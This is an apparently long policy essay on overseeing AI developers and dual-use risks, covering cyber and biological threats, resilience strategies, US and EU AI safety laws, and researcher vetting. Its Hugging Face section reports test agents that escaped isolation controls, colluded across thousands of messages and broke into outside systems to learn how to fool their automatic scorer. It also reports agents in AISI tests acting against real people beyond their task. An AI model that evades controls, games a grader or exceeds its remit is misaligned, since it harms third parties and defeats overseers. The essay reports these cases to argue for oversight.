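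Work that once required a skilled team may soon cost a few hundred dollars. For now, a developer can keep most people from using a model for such work by building safeguards into its public products, which is a reason to watch the developer instead of its customers. This approach stops working once somebody publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

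Actual attacks have so far been less dramatic than the tests. In November 2026 an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits, led the government to take some online services down for more than two days, though regular payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack with AI tools, as LBC reported in *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. It also reports the NCSC's view that the attackers behind the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks since September were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary attackers, but were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no new abilities.

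Faster and cheaper attacks can do enormous economic damage, and an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people. But none of this evidence shows that a small group can use AI to cause deaths on the scale Bostrom describes. Cyber capability is best seen as a serious and fast-growing danger that still falls short of his "easy nukes".

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented AI attack began inside OpenAI, and no human ordered it. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. As OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained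 credentials and a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to find clues about how to fool the automatic scorer. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment but joined it anyway.

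OpenAI had missed several warnings. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had also protected its internal tests less than its public products. It later found that adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less likely. It said its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

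Identity checks on customers or surveillance of the public would not have prevented any of this. The people who needed oversight worked for the developer, and someone needed the authority to stop a test when warnings appeared. The case therefore supports the need to oversee technologists, but not the public.

It also shows how limited outside oversight can be when a company grants it voluntarily. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues said they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, and they praised OpenAI's openness. But they did not examine how OpenAI had run its own inquiry, or whether its planned remedies would work. They also admitted making some decisions about the text partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.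 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour back to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

Official testers have had incidents too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Giving a public body the job of testing dangerous models also raises the question of who checks its precautions.

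### Hardening society instead of watching people

The main alternative to greater oversight is resilience, making society harder to damage and quicker to recover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They also doubt that governments can keep powerful models away from bad actors for long, because building a model with a given capability gets cheaper every year. A policy that relies on restricting access would need increasingly intrusive controls and would leave society unprepared when they failed.

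Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model often lacks the information needed to identify what its output will be used for. A fraudulent email may look just like ordinary marketing, and only the sender knows what the link will do. They would therefore put most of the defences in email filters and web browsers. Their argument is convincing for fraud, because the email has to pass through systems that defenders control. An infectious disease doesn't have to pass through comparable defences unless someone has already built them into the places where people meet.

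Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more ambitious programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies, such as those for cleaner indoor air and more secure software, that help people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. But he does not think defence will necessarily be enough. In a follow-up in January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This would require a good deal of oversight of chips but not of people.

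Both proposals rely on differential technological development, Bostrom's term for trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. This requires someone to fund the protection before there is much demand for it, and sometimes to hold back the dangerous product in the meantime, but it doesn't require a permanent ban. A tool that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on who gets it first.

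Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, the danger may have been exaggerated. The defenders' head start would also have been very short, since AISI was reporting results for GPT-5.5 by May.

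### Could defences outrun a pandemic?

Vaccines are the best-known biological defence, and during Covid they were developed faster than ever before. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine that December. Testing and production accounted for most of the delay. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time between genome and vaccine to 100 days.

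A simple illustrative calculation shows why even 100 days may be too long. Suppose that each infected person infects three others, and that this takes five days. There are 20 such rounds in 100 days, and if nobody changed their behaviour the last round alone would contain

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion people.

If clean air and masks halved transmission from the start, each person would infect 1.5 others and the last round would contain

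1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 people.

Real epidemics are messier because people stay at home when frightened, and filters don't work the same way on a crowded bus as in an office. If a thousand people had caught the disease at the beginning, the second figure would be 3.3 million. Still, a fairly modest reduction in transmission can give enough time for a vaccine. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps also help against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, so builders can install them years in advance.

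Early detection helps for the same reason. The 100 days cannot start until somebody notices the disease, and in the first scenario new infections triple every five days. If the disease is noticed 20 days sooner, there are 81 times fewer new infections at that point. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage without waiting for patients to fall ill. This is a form of surveillance, but it can cover a whole city without recording who is infected.

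These measures are ordinary, but they need large-scale funding. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* estimates that spending to reduce these risks is already in the billions of dollars a year, but still describes the problem as somewhat neglected. With clean air in most public buildings, routine sewage testing and factories ready to make vaccines, many outbreaks would no longer threaten civilisation, whether they came from an attacker, an accident or nature. Until those defences exist, an attacker has a lead of several months over defenders, and restricting who can make a dangerous pathogen is the more dependable protection.

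### Repairing software before attackers strike

Defenders can move much faster in computer security. Before releasing its code, a software company can check it with the same AI model an attacker would use, and a single repair can protect every customer. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

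A fix protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later many computers still lacked it, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt hospitals across England. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes that step faster too.

After the December results, the NCSC told organisations to find and address flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many will find this difficult. A hospital, for example, cannot restart its equipment whenever a supplier sends an update, and a hasty repair may break something else. But defences could still improve a lot, because 88 per cent of incidents in large organisations began in one of four familiar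 ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, and organisations already know how to make most of these methods harder.

Ordinary security rules could therefore remove much of the danger from AI-assisted hacking without anyone monitoring the public. They would do least for old industrial machinery that its owners cannot update. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively, but a power station or water company may need years to replace the equipment it depends on.

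## How can the companies that build powerful AI be overseen?

Only OpenAI had a say in the decision to continue the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers and companies have since proposed many ways to give outsiders a say. These range from requiring companies to publish a safety plan, which gives outsiders information, to requiring a licence that an official can withdraw, which lets outsiders act on that information. So far, American law on overseeing AI companies consists almost entirely of measures that provide information.

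Companies do not have to comply with a bill until it passes and takes effect, and several of the most discussed proposals are not yet bills.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Strongest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Incident reports, backed by fines |
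| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports, backed by fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Compulsory outside audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with the main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Official recognition of auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Outside auditor, with no legal sanction |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Emergency order to stop a model |
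| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Draft under negotiation | Power to block a release |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft sent to members of Congress | Halt ordered by a federal judge |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not an introduced bill | Charter needed to operate |

### Published safety plans

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents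 in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

The plan has to explain how the company tests for such risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. If the company changes the plan materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It must also publish a summary of its risk tests by the time it releases a new model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

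Because each company writes its own plan, a careful company binds itself to more than a careless one. A company can also weaken its plan if it explains why. But a company that breaks its plan or misleads the public about it now breaks the law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further by creating an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for every plan.

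California's fines are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

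Authorities learn what went wrong from incident reports, rather than from safety plans, which describe what a company intends to do. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if a life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and reports there go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill, would allow seven days.

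The definition of an incident matters more than these differences. In California, a model's escape from control or the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would drop the harm requirement for escapes and thefts. Officials could then learn from near misses, as aviation authorities do, but they would also receive more reports about trivial events.

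Each of these deadlines starts when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a 72-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI realise any sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The public may also learn little from the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary.

Employees can report dangers when their company does not. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who tell the authorities that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who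 found the same problem would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor. From January 2028, those with revenue above $500 million will need an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

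A compliance audit shows only whether a company has followed its own plan. Suppose the plan promises one test before each release to check whether the model helps with biological weapons. If the company runs the test, it passes the audit, even if the test is so easy that every model would pass.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge at least every six months whether the company's precautions were adequate. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

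Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. This test is permissive. If a verifier valued a model's benefits at $50 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, the model would pass even with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $40 billion. There is no accepted way to estimate any of these numbers, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

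California is trying to create a profession of AI auditors, but it does not yet require developers to hire them. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards would count as relevant evidence, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that, from January 2029, bans unregistered people from auditing compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it.

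The White House Accord is weaker still. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a promise that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. A company that broke it would suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has recorded. An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the company on an ongoing basis, with access to its staff, systems and unreleased models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such evaluators in September 2026 and committed his own company to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

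Other dangerous industries already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can walk into the control room and read the maintenance logs. These inspectors work for the government, whereas AI evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. The company can limit their visit, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator who objects can only leave or complain publicly, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid public complaints.

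The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be in a stronger position because they could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would have seven days to tell the government if they decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This arrangement would have been useful at OpenAI in the early summer, if the verifier had recognised the importance of warnings that managers missed. It also creates a security risk, because a spy could bribe or deceive any of the additional people given access to a powerful model.

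### Power to stop a model

The US government already reviews some models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. In an executive order of June 2026, Trump asked for a month of early access, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. The framework for these reviews is confidential. In a September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

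The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face the 3 per cent fine. These powers apply to models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory in California.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, so the Secretary could keep a model out of use for about 135 days before having to make a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would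 have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, the Secretary could argue that a dangerous model qualifies today even if any deaths are years away. A court might well require a more urgent risk.

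Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold but gives the decision to a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a halt would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

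Going to a judge first makes it harder for an administration to punish a company for its politics. It also takes time, and the judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence from two sides claiming expertise. The FRONTIER Act's order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and the argument comes afterwards. That seems better when a model is already attacking other people's computers. For a disputed release, where a few days' delay would do little harm, the case for Anthropic's route is stronger.

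Senate negotiators are working on a third version. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a draft that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A power that applied only to releases would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

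### Licences and charters

A licence requires the company to show that its model is safe before it may proceed, whereas a power to block requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that developers above a computing threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing a system, and would face steep daily fines if they refused.

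Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework is the most demanding proposal (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and a new federal authority would charter smaller companies. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

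Much of the framework has little to do with preventing catastrophe. It would bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and would require their boards to include a union representative. It doesn't yet define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a hospital that adapts an existing model would need a charter. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, comparing AI to banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where companies must meet public conditions before they may operate.

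Her comparison is a better argument for licensing in principle than for requiring licences now. A drug company knows roughly what evidence a regulator will accept, because clinical trials measure whether patients live or recover. No comparable test exists for a general-purpose AI model. Even expert evaluators misjudge what the next model will do, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its Zero Energy network. An authority could still license what it knows how to check, such as protection against theft and a working means of shutting a model down, but it would be premature for an official to certify that a frontier model was safe in general.

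Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would go beyond licensing. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### One break-in under three regimes

Suppose a very large developer in California tells an AI agent to find weaknesses in a practice network. The agent reaches the internet, breaks into an accounting firm's servers and copies clients' files. The developer discovers this on Monday morning and shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the accounting firm loses $2 million.

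| Regime | Whom must the developer tell? | How soon? | Who could stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Probably nobody, unless the agent deceived its developer | 15 days if it did | Only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Under Secretary for AI Security | 72 hours, so by Thursday morning | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Anthropic's proposal (draft) | The Department of Commerce, if this is a "major" incident | 72 hours for an outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk | A federal judge, at the department's request |

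Under SB 53, the break-in would not qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk, because $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The loss of control would not qualify as a reportable incident either, because it injured no one. The developer would have to file a report only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might still require someone to warn the clients.

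The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as an incident whether or not it does any harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the bill, concludes that any model that breaks out of its test environment probably counts as a loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off. If the company did report the incident, the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment by a licensed verifier.

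Suppose the developer wants to resume the tests on Tuesday. California could not prevent it under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act, but would need to show that the next escape might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge of much the same thing. Under all three regimes, some incidents would be serious enough to report but would not let the government halt the tests. An official with the power to pause one type of test for a week, on weaker evidence, could respond to these incidents at modest cost to the company.

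### Would strict rules protect the leading companies?

Critics of licensing say it would protect the leading companies. Compliance has large fixed costs. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue 20 per cent. The leading companies' support for regulation adds to the suspicion. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law.

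AI companies' support for a rule is weak evidence of whom it favours, because a company might back a rule out of self-interest, out of real concern or because it already does what the rule requires. The rule's design is better evidence. Illinois requires its audit only of companies with over $500 million in revenue, so it burdens the leaders but not their smaller rivals. A licence that everyone needs before starting work would weigh more heavily on the smaller companies. Jayapal's framework would do some of both, because it would require small companies to have charters but also break up the combinations of cloud and AI businesses that help the largest companies dominate.

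However, exempting newcomers carries a safety risk. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on AI but had not yet sold anything would have to publish reports on its releases and disclose incidents, but it would not need an audit. Anthropic's framework applies to companies with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion. This rule is better for catching a well-funded laboratory with no product, and it would still exempt small companies.

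The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. This keeps the rules from gradually extending to small companies, but it could become a serious weakness if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

### Who knows enough to inspect?

Regulators often depend on the companies they regulate for information, staff and technical advice. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries frequently obtain regulation designed for their benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. An AI regulator would be easy to capture because few people understand frontier models and the companies can pay them far more than a government can.

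There are already signs of this dependence. California's SB 813 requires the working groups on audit standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. The federal review of new models gives officials 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who says Trump delayed signing the longer version after industry pushback. Neither example proves capture. A shorter review may be better policy, and engineers from rival companies can expose one another's excuses, though the companies share an interest in standards that all of them can meet.

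Regulators that depend on the companies they oversee can miss serious dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf, partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that FAA officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both accidents.

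Governments can reduce the problem by hiring their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute builds difficult tests and publishes results unwelcome to developers, which suggests that a public body can attract capable people. Governments still need the companies' cooperation to test a model before release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives a verifier that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bars payments that depend on the result, but for verifiers it leaves the rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Although few organisations would take the job without this immunity, it removes one reason to be strict.

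Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a remedy on industrial polluters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally a factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI because judging a company's precautions is much harder than measuring smoke. But Congress could adopt the other two changes by having the Under Secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on the developers.

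## Should individual researchers be vetted or restricted?

A laboratory can pass every audit and still employ someone who steals a pathogen or copies an AI model. Some governments therefore vet the people who do dangerous work as well as the organisations that employ them, and occasionally restrict what anyone may study or publish. The United States has done both for decades in biology and nuclear weapons work, and its experience can help show what similar rules could achieve for AI researchers.

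### Clearance to handle dangerous pathogens

Nobody in the United States may legally work with dangerous strains of anthrax until the FBI has checked their background. Anthrax is one of the "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government considers a severe potential threat to people, animals or plants. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* and the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describe the procedure:

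1. The laboratory's responsible official sends the person's details to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture.
2. That agency issues an identifying number for the person.
3. The person fills in an FBI form, the official reviews and signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with the person's fingerprints.
4. FBI analysts search their databases and decide whether the law bars the applicant.
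5. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or refuses access.

The databases cover crime, immigration and terrorism, and include veterans' mental health records and Canadian police data. The law bars fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and anyone convicted of or indicted for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars citizens of countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Someone who has used cannabis in the past year can fail the check even in a state where cannabis is legal. Approval lasts three years, and the FBI receives an automatic alert if the person is arrested during that time.

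According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 report, 8,902 people had this approval at the end of that year. The FBI found 18 people ineligible that year. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. Since the checks began, the FBI has barred 500 people in 88,536 assessments, or about one in 177.

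These figures don't show whether the checks prevent attacks. At Bostrom's guess of one attacker in a million people, a group this small would probably contain no attackers even without the checks. The checks may also deter some people from applying. But a search of official records will miss a dangerous person who has no record.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 may have come from a researcher with years of trusted access. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

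Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1 agents, must now also assess whether staff are suitable before and during their access. About half of the 230 registered organisations hold Tier 1 agents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, each laboratory designs its own assessment, and drug tests and credit checks are optional.

### Watching people who work with nuclear weapons

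The US military goes much further with people who work with nuclear weapons. They must pass a security investigation, a medical and psychological screening and an interview before an officer certifies them, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Their commanders then keep evaluating them. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), participants agree to let officials review information such as medical, police and employment records and credit reports. They must also report any behaviour of their own or a colleague's that might make someone unreliable. A certifying official can suspend a person from nuclear duties without starting formal removal.

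In 1990 the nuclear programme covered about 66,500 people. In the preceding years it had permanently removed less than 4 per cent of its members annually, a rate that would mean up to about 2,700 removals a year. The pathogen checks reject far fewer people, partly because they screen for legal disqualifications, while the nuclear programme also screens for negligence, heavy drinking and poor mental health.

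The programme depends on colleagues reporting concerns about each other, and GAO found that they rarely did. In one Navy case, a man's colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem killing anyone. Nobody told the programme's officials, and he killed three people and then himself. The Pentagon responded by drafting rules that required people to report such concerns. That gives people an official reason to report a friend, though many will still be reluctant.

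The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* describes a similar scheme that the department runs for people with access to nuclear materials and explosive devices. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a new certification every year and, for some posts, a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a lie detector test. In 2003 the National Academies concluded that lie detectors were not accurate enough to rely on for this kind of screening.

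Both nuclear schemes apply to people who want access to particular weapons, materials or buildings. The Pentagon keeps vetted posts to the minimum it needs, and anyone who dislikes the intrusion can do other work. These conditions make heavy vetting tolerable but would be hard to reproduce across a whole field of research.

### Secret inventions and secret ideas

Governments have also tried to control knowledge. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Breaking one is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, though the official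 figures do not show how many people they bind.

In 1978 the US government used the Invention Secrecy Act to bar George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, from disclosing an encryption device he had designed and applied to patent. It withdrew the order within months after a public outcry. The Act would do little to control AI research, because it depends on inventors applying for patents, and AI researchers can instead post a method online or keep it as a trade secret.

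The Atomic Energy Act goes further and, in principle, treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The main test of this "born secret" doctrine came in March 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had little scientific training and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

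Six months later a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* published the article, and no appeal court ever ruled on whether the doctrine was constitutional. The injunction had kept one magazine from publishing the article, but other people could still study the same sources.

Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. Building one also requires scarce materials and a large industry, so secrecy was only one of several obstacles. But anyone with suitable hardware can run a published AI model, so secrecy matters more for AI than it did for Morland's diagram.

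### Voluntary restraint at Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without any law. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures that matched the risk, but that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, published guidelines that the institutions it funded had to follow.

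Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the leading researchers knew one another, and the pause was short. The organisers also largely left deliberate misuse off the agenda. AI researchers have had less success. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused.

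The United States now regulates pathogen research through required approvals and conditions on federal funding. Laboratories must get permission for a few named types of experiment, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received two such requests, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. The broader category of "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more contagious or deadly, has been much harder to define. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, a much more serious threat to universities than to privately funded laboratories.

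### Proposals to watch AI researchers

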